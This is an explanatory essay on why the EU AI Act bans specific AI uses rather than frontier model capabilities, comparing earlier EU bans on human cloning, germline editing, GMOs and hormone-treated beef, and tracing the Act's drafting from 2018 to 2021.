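# Why the EU AI Act bans specific AI uses but not frontier model capabilities

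## What the AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national parliaments first passing their own versions. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows the Act's risk categories for AI products as a pyramid with four levels. Most products are at the bottom and carry no new duties. One level up, companies mainly have to be open with the public, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a machine. The third level covers "high-risk" products, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. A company may sell these only if it meets a long set of requirements on risk management and testing. The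 top level covers the practices that Article 5 of the Act bans outright.

The Act covers the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in a separate chapter rather than giving them their own level in this pyramid. Their providers must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk that arises from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act does not ban any capability, so a model does not become illegal just because it shows a dangerous ability in testing.

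### Models and systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training on data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An AI system is the product or service that somebody builds around a model, with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to other software. ChatGPT is a system built around GPT models. One model can be used in thousands of systems, from a bank's helpline to a homework tutor, whose makers have never met the model's developers. The Act's term for such a versatile model is "general-purpose AI model". People in the field call the most capable ones at any given time "frontier models", a term the Act does not use.

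The law treats AI systems and AI models separately. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes AI systems from simpler software by their "capability to infer", meaning that they work out from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, rather than only following rules that people wrote. "Capability" here is a test of whether the law applies, not a measure of danger. The bans in Article 5 all apply to AI systems, so they do not cover a model that sits on its developer's servers with no product around it.

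Supervision roughly follows the same division. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, widened an exception for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most of those too, including when the model and the system come from two firms in the same corporate group.

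A rule about AI can target a use, an effect or a capability. A use is what somebody does with a system, or what its maker offers it for. An effect is what happens to people as a result. A capability is what a model can do if asked, even if nobody ever asks. For example, the ability to write very persuasive text is a capability. If a firm has a model with that ability write to lonely pensioners about a worthless investment, that is a use, and the pensioners' losses are an effect. Regulators need different evidence for each. Contracts and advertisements often reveal a forbidden use. An effect may be visible only after people have suffered it, unless the regulator can prove beforehand that it is likely. To establish a capability, somebody has to test the model, and a test can miss an ability that a determined user later brings out.

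### The eight practices in Article 5

The 2024 text bans eight practices:

1. manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause harm;
2. exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause harm;
3. social scoring, where a score for behaviour or personality leads to unjustified or out-of-context ill-treatment;
4. predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
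5. building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
6. inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
7. sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation;
8. identifying people remotely by their biometrics, in real time and in public, for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

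A ninth, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, joined the list in 2026.

For seven of the eight practices it covers, Article 5 bans placing the system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. For the eighth, real-time biometric identification, it bans only the use. Writers on the Act often call all these bans "use-based", which is therefore slightly inaccurate. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a system available in the EU. A company that sells a city a social scoring system therefore breaks the law at the sale, even if no official has used the system yet. Giving the software away would not avoid the ban, because the Act's exemption for much free and open-source AI does not cover practices banned by Article 5,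 as Orrick points out.

All eight prohibitions define the banned practice by its purpose or effect. The ban on inferring emotions is the clearest case. An employer may not monitor staff with software that reads emotions from faces, but may use it in the same workplace for medical or safety reasons. A shop that used it on customers would fall outside the ban, although the high-risk rules cover emotion recognition. The software can do the same thing in all three settings. The ban on social scoring depends more on effect. It covers a score only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate to the person's conduct or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Article 5 also does not forbid development, so a company that builds a system but never releases or uses it does not infringe.

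The bans also differ from the rules for models in who judges the risk. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter on Article 5, describes the approach as "top-down" because the legislators themselves decided which practices carry an unacceptable risk and left nobody to reconsider that question afterwards. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 still takes a case-by-case assessment of whether a given product counts as, for example, social scoring. But if it does, the seller cannot defend the product by arguing that it has managed the risk well. For the most capable models, the provider judges the risk first, by evaluating the model and choosing how to reduce the risks.

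### Red lines, and three ways to write a ban

Campaigners and diplomats use "frontier red line" to mean a proposed internationally agreed limit on what advanced AI may do or be able to do. The best-known appeal for such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI figures backed it at its launch in September 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and announced the initiative, argued that nations "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

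That formula does not specify what kind of rule would follow. Suppose a developer testing a new general-purpose model finds that it can give someone with little training serious help in making a dangerous pathogen.

A use prohibition would outlaw making pathogens with the help of AI, or selling a system for that purpose. The model itself would stay legal, and so would an AI laboratory assistant that a biotechnology company builds on it. Someone who asked either one for help with a weapon would break the law, but would very likely be breaking other criminal laws anyway, and the authorities might learn of it too late. Bans of this type work well when the forbidden purpose is visible in the product, but badly when the same product serves a great many students and one person who wants to make a poison.

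A capability prohibition would forbid a developer to release a model, or in a stricter version to continue developing it, because of the help the model can give, whatever the developer intended. Such a rule applies before anyone is hurt and does not rely on catching the user. But it has considerable drawbacks. Governments would have to agree on how much help counts as "serious", find a test that measures it, and give somebody the authority to run that test. They would also lose some benefits, because the knowledge needed to assist with a pathogen overlaps with the knowledge needed to assist with a vaccine.

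A conditional prohibition would forbid release only while stated safeguards are missing or the risk remains unacceptable. The developer might train the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, filter its answers, and give only vetted laboratories access to the sensitive biology. It could release the model if it showed that these safeguards block the dangerous help. Most of the dispute would then be about which safeguards are sufficient and whether they last. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. The EU's 2026 deepfake ban is already partly of this type, because it covers some systems only if they lack adequate safeguards.

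The Act applies none of the three to the model in this example. Its provider has to assess and mitigate the danger, which in practice could lead to the same safeguards as a conditional prohibition. But a conditional prohibition would bar the provider from releasing the model until the conditions were met, whereas under the Act the provider needs no permit, and it is up to the Commission to intervene if the safeguards are poor.

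### How the EU makes a law

A member state that found this too weak could not simply add its own bans. One stated purpose of the Act is to stop national governments from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it, so that products can move freely across the single market. The passage refers only to systems, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers national rules aimed at models. Still, anyone who wants a new ban in Europe has good reason to seek it in the Act itself.

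Almost every EU law starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which alone has the general right to propose laws. Its draft goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit. Either can amend the draft. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the two can go through up to three rounds, or "readings", but they settle more than 85% of laws by the start of the second. Both must approve an identical text for it to become law, as the European Parliament explains.

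In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors handle the politically sensitive ones. The governments may then adopt a "general approach", which gives the Parliament an idea of their shared position before it votes on its own.

Most of the bargaining happens in trilogues, closed meetings where negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission look for a compromise. Any deal they reach is informal and can still fail, because each side must then formally approve it.

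The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months. During a state's term, its officials chair most of the Council's working parties, and its representatives negotiate in the trilogues on behalf of all the governments. The presidency has to strike a deal with the Parliament that enough of the other governments will accept, and it usually wants to do so before its term ends. A government that dislikes a clause can therefore keep resisting it during the trilogues by telling the presidency that it will not support the result. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023, when the argument over general-purpose models reached its decisive stage.

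Two laws have gone through this procedure, the AI Act itself and the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU dated the AI Act's decisive trilogue to 6–8 December 2023, and the European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* lists the formal steps that followed. The Commission proposed the Omnibus as part of a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus added the ninth ban and postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the votes on it.

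The original eight bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says they became enforceable only on 2 August of that year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 6–8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement in the fifth and final trilogue |
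| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament votes for the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature of the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans start to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties |
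| 2 August 2025 | The bans become enforceable; the duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 26 March 2026 | The Parliament adopts its position on the Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | The Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement on it |
| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament passes the Omnibus |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
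| 8 July 2026 | Signature of the Omnibus |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the AI Act; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Start date of the ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |

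## Before AI: how the EU has banned technologies, from human cloning to the GMO moratorium

The EU had some experience of banning technologies before it began writing rules for AI. Within a year of the news that scientists had cloned a sheep, many European governments had signed a ban on cloning people, which still stands. Around the same time, and without passing a law, governments stopped approving new genetically modified organisms (GMOs), mostly crops, for about six years. The EU has also banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since the 1980s, despite losing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

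### Reproductive cloning

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They had replaced an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of the ewe's cell and implanted the resulting embryo in another sheep. Human reproductive cloning would use this technique, called nuclear transfer, to produce a child. Researchers can also use it to grow cells for study or treatment, without a pregnancy. European countries disagreed about this second use because it involves creating and then destroying a human embryo, but hardly any government defended reproductive cloning.

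The EU itself acted through patent law. Article 6 of *Directive 98/44/EC on the legal protection of biotechnological inventions* (1998) bars patents on "processes for cloning human beings" on the grounds that exploiting them would offend public order or morality. It also bars patents on altering the human germ line and on using human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes. Without a patent, a company that developed a cloning method could not keep competitors from copying it, so investors had less reason to fund the work. But the directive did not make cloning illegal, and a clinic that did not care about patents could ignore it.

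Such exclusions can still matter a great deal. *The EU legal framework on clinical trials directed to therapeutic germline gene* (Faltus and de Miguel Beriain, 2023) describes how the EU's Court of Justice applied the clause on embryos in its 2011 *Brüstle* judgment. The court ruled out patents on inventions that depend on destroying human embryos, and it counted a newly fertilised egg as an embryo.

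The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, banned human cloning itself. Its *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) prohibits any intervention that aims to create a person genetically identical to someone else, alive or dead, and states may not make exceptions. Two people count as genetically identical if they have the same nuclear genes, so the ban covers both nuclear transfer and artificially splitting an embryo into twins.

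This bans an act with a particular aim, not the technique itself. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) stresses that the Protocol does not prohibit cloning techniques in cell biology, and calls these techniques an important tool for developing medicines. The Protocol also lets each country define "human being", so governments that disagreed about the status of embryos could sign the same document.

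The reasons in the explanatory report mostly concern dignity. According to the report, deliberately copying somebody makes a person serve other people's plans, and everyone has an interest in having genes that no third party chose. In the report's view, cloning would not be justified even in a future case where the clone served no one else's purposes. Proof that cloning had become medically safe would therefore not undermine the ban.

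The protocol is legally weaker than its wording suggests. It took effect in 2001, after five ratifications, and binds only the states that have ratified it, any of which can leave at a little over three months' notice. Britain did not sign because it had not yet signed the parent convention. The Independent quoted a health department spokeswoman as saying that British law already prohibited human reproductive cloning. In November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that it did not, because the 1990 law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve. Parliament passed a short Act against reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later overturned the ruling. The episode shows the advantage of defining a ban by the result, as the protocol does, since a definition tied to one technique may not cover later ones.

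The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, also prohibits reproductive cloning. The Charter dates from 2000 and became binding in 2009, and Article 3(2) lists the prohibition among the principles that apply in medicine and biology. Eurac Research, an Italian research centre, credits this unusually strong focus on medicine to Guy Braibant and Stefano Rodotà, who represented the French and Italian governments in the drafting. According to the official explanations in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 3*, the Charter neither authorises nor prohibits other forms of cloning.

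However, the Charter applies only to the EU's institutions and to member states when they are implementing EU law, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 51*. It also gives the EU no new powers. The EU therefore could not fund or authorise reproductive cloning, but a private clinic that cloned a child would answer to national law. The Charter's ban on eugenic practices has the same gap, and a study summarised in the Swiss Academy of Sciences' *Genome editing in humans* proposes extending that ban expressly to private actors.

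Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid claimed that it had, but it never let independent scientists test the child. It is hard to say how much the law has done to prevent human cloning. Cloned animals often die early or have serious defects, few people want to clone themselves, and no industry has lobbied for permission, so the ban has never faced much pressure.

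### A ban that works through clinical trials

Altering the human germ line has more serious defenders. The germ line consists of eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them, and an early embryo contains the material for all of these. Changes to the germ line pass to the patient's descendants, whereas ordinary gene therapy affects only the patient. In theory, doctors could use such changes to remove a hereditary disease from a family.

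*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) bans, in one sentence of Article 90, gene therapy trials that result in "modifications to the subject's germ line genetic identity". The sentence does not need to mention treatment or sale, because a company must submit clinical trial results to get authorisation to market a medicine in the EU. As Faltus and de Miguel Beriain point out, permission to offer a therapy would be useless if the law did not also permit the trials needed to develop it. Enforcing the ban also takes little extra work, because authorities already examine every trial before it starts.

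Parliament added this ban during the negotiations on an earlier directive on trials, explaining only briefly that it matched the EU's declared policy. The argument for keeping it in 2014 was that the new regulation should not be weaker than the old directive. Legislators never explained what "genetic identity" means, so it is open to dispute whether correcting a gene that causes a disease changes a person's genetic identity. Faltus and de Miguel Beriain think that some corrective treatments might be lawful, because legislators could have written just "germ line" if they had wanted to exclude every change.

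They also ask whether Article 90 covers tests on embryos. If the law regards an embryo as an object, testing a treatment on it is not a clinical trial and Article 90 does not apply. But without trial results the developer could not get authorisation, so the treatment still could not reach the market. The two scholars would rather count embryos as trial participants, which would bring in the rules on consent and make a trial very difficult for other reasons.

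Article 90 has gaps that only national law can fill. It does not cover a doctor's single attempt to treat one patient, because that is not a trial, or basic research on embryos, which is a matter for each country. Germany prohibits changing an embryo's germ line altogether. As of 2023, Faltus and de Miguel Beriain knew of no official application for a germ-line trial anywhere in the EU. The best-known case happened in China and became public largely because the scientist, He Jiankui, wanted publicity. In 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

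The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, contains a parallel ban on germline editing. Twenty-nine countries have ratified it, according to Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, published by a group that campaigns against such editing. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined the relevant article in June 2021 and decided that the conditions for changing it "were not met". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation 2264 (2023)* asked governments to go further and write a "clear and total prohibition" into national law. In the Assembly's view, the ban on starting a pregnancy with edited embryos should remain even if the technique becomes safe.

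The study summarised by SCNAT, however, calls the legal distinction between germ-line and other editing outdated and vague, and suggests exceptions for research and for future treatments of serious diseases. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amending much of the trials regulation, which gave the EU a chance to reopen the question. But a working document from the Council of the EU that sets out the amendments article by article contains no new wording for Article 90.

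### How five governments froze GMO approvals

A 1990 directive prohibited anyone from growing or selling a GMO in the EU until the authorities had examined its risks and approved it. A company applied to one country's authority. If other countries objected, the Commission drafted a decision and all the governments voted on it. The draft needed a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes.

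The last approvals under this system date from 1998. By then Europe had gone through several food scares, especially over "mad cow disease", and many consumers distrusted GM food. In June 1999, environment ministers meeting in Luxembourg agreed on stricter risk assessment, which according to Hansard's *HC Deb 06 July 1999 vol 334 cc438-40W* (1999) was to include indirect and delayed effects. But the new rules still had to pass the European Parliament, which would take years.

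Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new GMO authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling GMOs and tracing them through the food chain. Their joint statement, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), calls for a "tighter, more transparent framework" and for restoring public and market confidence. Seven other governments signed a milder statement that promised caution.

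Five of the fifteen member states could do this because a qualified majority then required 62 of 87 votes. The five held 30, which left the other governments with only 57. The Commission could adopt its own draft when ministers failed to decide, but it let the applications wait. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that 11 applications from seven member states were pending and that approvals were unlikely in the near future.

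Governments avoided calling this a moratorium because they had no legal power to impose one. The law obliged them to decide each application on its merits. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) quotes the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, who predicted a "de facto moratorium" but added that "legally-speaking we cannot call it that". In *European bioindustries call for a transparent approval system for genetically modified products* (1999), the biotechnology industry group EuropaBio welcomed the ministers' decision not to introduce a moratorium but deplored the statement by the governments that would refuse approvals.

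Because the GMO moratorium was not a law, governments could impose it quickly, and it was difficult to challenge in court because there was no legal act for a judge to annul. The lack of a law also meant that the moratorium had no scientific justification of its own, and that the governments had stated in advance the conditions for lifting it.

### The WTO case and the return of approvals

The United States and Canada began a WTO complaint in May 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Argentina joined them. Farmers in all three countries grew large amounts of GM maize and soya and were losing sales. The United States also argued, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that the freeze had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM products. The EU replied that it was defending its right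 to assess GMOs' risks carefully before allowing them onto the market.

The panel reported in September 2006. According to the WTO (2006) summary, it found a general de facto moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had categorically denied. The main violation was undue delay, which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health prohibits in approval procedures. The panel found such delay both in the moratorium and in 24 of the 27 individual applications in dispute. It also ruled against nine bans that member states had imposed on GM products already approved by the EU, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

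The ruling was narrower than much of the commentary implied. The panel did not decide whether GM foods are safe or equivalent to conventional ones. It rejected the argument that the moratorium itself needed a risk assessment, because it regarded the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not a separate health measure. The complainants did not challenge the EU's approval law. The Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, emphasised that the law still allowed bans on particular products that a government could support with a risk assessment. The EU did not appeal.

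By that time approvals had resumed. The labelling and traceability rules that the five governments had demanded began to apply in April 2004. In May the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn called Bt11 for import as food, after ministers failed to agree on whether to accept or reject it. The Commission granted many later approvals in the same way, after governments failed to reach a majority.

Most of those approvals were for imports. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, much of it genetically modified, so a lasting ban on imports would have been expensive for them. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 that the EU approved in 1998. The Commission approved a GM potato for cultivation in 2010, but the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2013.

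Many governments wanted no GM crops in their fields. *Environment Council* (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, 2005) reports that ministers upheld national bans that the Commission had proposed to lift. A WTO panel ruled against several such bans in 2006, and in February 2008 the EU was still reporting progress in its talks with the countries that had brought the case (WTO, 2008). It later settled with Canada and Argentina.

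Directive 2015/412 gave national bans on cultivation a legal basis. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude its territory, and the exclusion takes effect if the company does not object. After approval, a government can still prohibit cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects, but not because it disputes the EU's assessment of risks to health and the environment. The directive does not allow bans on imports. By the first deadline, in October 2015, 17 member states had asked to exclude their whole territory. Belgium had asked to exclude Wallonia, and the United Kingdom had asked to exclude Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

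In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that plants altered by gene editing are GMOs and need the same approval as other GMOs, even if a breeder could have obtained the same plant by older methods. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would escape most GMO requirements, and governments could not ban their cultivation. Other edited plants, including those made to tolerate herbicides, would stay under GMO law. The new rules include a two-year transition, so edited plants still fall under the old rules throughout 2026.

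### Precaution and hormone-treated beef

The five governments that blocked GMO approvals appealed to the precautionary principle, as edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations* reported. The principle allows authorities to act against a possible danger before science establishes how serious it is. The EU's treaties make it a basis of environmental policy but do not define it, and the EU's courts also apply it to health. In its 2000 guidance, the Commission said precautionary measures should start from a scientific evaluation, be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as evidence improves. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court accepted a ban despite scientific uncertainty, but held that a purely hypothetical risk would not justify one.

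Precaution is a better basis for a provisional ban than for a permanent one, because new evidence can require the authorities to reconsider. By contrast, the cloning protocol's ban does not depend on evidence about safety.

The EU's ban on hormones in beef shows that a ban can survive without evidence that satisfies outsiders. After a scandal over hormone residues in baby food, the EU's predecessor banned the use of hormones to make farm animals grow faster, and from 1989 it applied the ban to imported meat. American and Canadian ranchers routinely used these hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment and that the precautionary principle did not remove the need for one. The following year the WTO allowed the United States to impose punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European exports a year.

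The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and accepted the tariffs. It commissioned more studies, and in 2003 it made the ban permanent for oestradiol and provisional for five other hormones. In 2009 it reached a deal with the United States that opened the European market to more beef from untreated cattle, and the tariffs later ended. European farmers had little reason to object to the ban because it also kept out foreign competitors.

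The hormone ban was never fully enforced. Inspectors can find synthetic hormones in meat, but animals produce some of the banned hormones naturally, so their illegal use is harder to prove. An illegal trade developed, and in 1995 criminals in Belgium murdered Karel Van Noppen, a veterinary inspector who had been investigating it.

### What the lasting bans have in common

| | Human reproductive cloning | Germ-line trials | GMO moratorium | Hormone-treated beef |
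|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | An act, defined by its aim: creating a genetically identical person | An act: a gene therapy trial that changes the germ line | Products with a shared property: all new GMOs awaiting approval | An act, treating animals with growth hormones, and the meat that results |
| Legal form | National laws, a Council of Europe treaty and the EU Charter, plus a bar on patents | One sentence in an EU regulation | No statute; a declared refusal to approve | EU directives |
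| Evidence needed | None about safety; the ban rests on dignity | None specified; legislators cited existing policy | None offered for the freeze itself; governments cited gaps in the rules | A risk assessment, which the WTO found inadequate |
| Commercial interests | Very small | Small so far | Large: seed companies, exporters, livestock farmers | Large abroad, small in the EU |
| Can authorities detect a breach? | Yes, if they can test the child and the original | Yes for trials, which need approval; hard for secret treatment | Yes; sale needs approval, and tests can identify known GMOs | Partly; natural hormones are hard to prove |
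| How long it lasted | Since 1998; treaty in force since 2001 | Since 2001 | 1998–2004 | Since the 1980s |

Four cases are a small sample, and the two bans on altering or copying people have hardly been tested. Still, in every ban that held, the people who would have gained from lifting it had little influence inside the EU. That condition would be hard to meet for a ban on frontier AI. GMOs offer the best evidence for the pattern, because the technology was the same but the outcomes differed. Imports resumed, which European livestock farmers needed, while cultivation, which most European farmers could do without, remains rare.

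Bans were also easier to keep when they continued by default. Written rules cover cloning, germ-line trials and hormones, and they stay in place until someone gathers enough support to repeal them. The GMO moratorium depended on a group of governments continuing to refuse approvals, even though the written law required them to decide. Once the new labelling rules arrived, those governments had also lost their stated reason for refusing.

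The lasting bans were narrow as well. Scientists could still clone cells, doctors could develop gene therapies that affect only the patient, and farmers could raise cattle without hormones. This gave people with a legitimate interest in the technology less reason to fight the ban. The moratorium, however, stopped every new GMO, whatever its risks or benefits.

A ban is probably more durable if it has a justification that does not depend on safety data. The cloning ban has one, and Directive 2015/412 was designed to give governments others, such as land use. But the hormone ban has survived without one, although the EU faced years of tariffs over it. Reliable detection seems to matter more for a ban's effect than for its survival. Because of the illegal hormone trade, some treated meat still reached consumers, but the EU kept the ban.

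## 2018 to April 2021: why the Commission built the law around uses

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them for advice on ethics and policy. In April 2021 it proposed a law that sorted AI systems by purpose and banned four uses. Many people called for red lines during those three years, and nearly all of those lines were limits on uses.

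### The expert group and its red lines

The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

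The guidelines the Commission published in April 2019 no longer contained the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". They referred instead to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh up. Metzinger told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, for *No red lines*, that industry representatives had pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member of the group, gave a similar account, and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

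This account comes from the members who lost the argument, but Metzinger had made the same complaints before the guidelines were published. In *AI at the Service of Society*, a set of slides dated three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) complained that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. By Klöver and Fanta's count, companies and their lobby groups supplied 26 of the 52 members, while only four members were experts in ethics.

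Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, accused the Commission's group of whitewashing. He used "ethics washing" to mean that companies debate ethics to delay or prevent binding law. He still thought the group's guidelines were better than anything in the United States or China. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes him calling them "a compromise of which I am not proud".

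The group also argued about long-term risks. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on AI systems that might one day become intelligent enough to act independently of people, or develop consciousness. Metzinger considered this very unlikely but thought the guidelines should not ignore it. Two other members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed. The group cut it to a footnote, which says that many members consider such risks unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019), he expressed disappointment.

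Losing this section probably mattered more for frontier models than losing the phrase "red lines". Most of Metzinger and Bergmann's list concerned uses of AI, and much of it reappeared later. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of citizens, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which compared options for the law. The 2021 proposal banned such scoring by public authorities, restricted live facial recognition by the police, and required chatbots to be recognisable as machines. It left out weapons because military matters fall under the EU's separate rules on foreign and security policy. But the warning about very capable AI did not reappear in 2021, even as a subject for monitoring.

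### The White Paper and the facial recognition ban that was dropped

Ursula von der Leyen, who became the Commission's president in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, which sets out ideas for consultation. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, called it "too vague, too soon" in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background.

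The White Paper proposed binding requirements only for high-risk AI. In general, an application would count as high-risk if it was used in a sensitive sector, such as health care, and the particular use was likely to create significant risks. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally not count, because that use is unlikely to create significant risks.

A draft of the White Paper, leaked to the press in January 2020, had gone further on facial recognition. It discussed banning companies and public authorities from using the technology in public spaces for a fixed period, perhaps three to five years, while experts worked out how to assess and manage its risks. The ban would have been conditional, because time and better safeguards could have ended it. But the Commission was unenthusiastic even in the draft, which warned that a moratorium could hold back the technology. The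 Commission dropped the idea from the published White Paper and promised a public debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify using facial recognition in public spaces.

More than 1,250 people and organisations commented on the White Paper. On remote biometric identification in public, 28% wanted a general ban and another 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it. Only 6.2% thought no further rules were necessary. When asked whether new requirements should be limited to high-risk AI, 42.5% agreed and 30.6% had doubts. Businesses mostly liked this limit, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

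### Parliament and civil society ask for more

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, liability for damage and intellectual property. The ethics resolution included a full draft regulation. Parliament also wanted to concentrate on high-risk AI, and proposed to identify it by combining a list of sectors with a list of uses, such as recruitment, grading students and granting loans. Its proposal would have banned private companies from using facial recognition to identify people in public places, and allowed public authorities to do so only under strict conditions.

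The European Commission adopted most of Parliament's high-risk uses but rejected the broad sectors, which had also been part of its own White Paper. It pointed out that document-management software is low-risk even in the justice system, and that a seemingly harmless sector may contain a dangerous application. This made the classification depend even more on each system's purpose.

In January 2021 more than 60 organisations, led by the digital rights network EDRi, asked the Commission in an open letter for red lines, including bans on social scoring, predictive policing, and AI that decides about welfare benefits or migration. The Commission also registered a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal EU petition, against biometric mass surveillance. Like Metzinger and Bergmann, the campaigners were mainly worried about governments and companies using AI against people. They did not ask for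 a ban on releasing models above some level of ability.

### A law modelled on product safety

The Commission based its proposal on the EU's rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The law sets general safety requirements for these products, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. Before selling a product, the manufacturer checks and documents that it meets the requirements, a process called "conformity assessment". For some products, an independent body must take part. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product throughout the EU. National authorities can inspect the product later and order a recall.

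The proposal applied this procedure to high-risk AI. For most stand-alone systems, including those that screen job applicants, the provider could do the assessment itself. An independent body would take part if the AI was a safety component of a product that already needed outside checks, and in some cases if the system identified people remotely by their biometrics. Providers would have to repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system.

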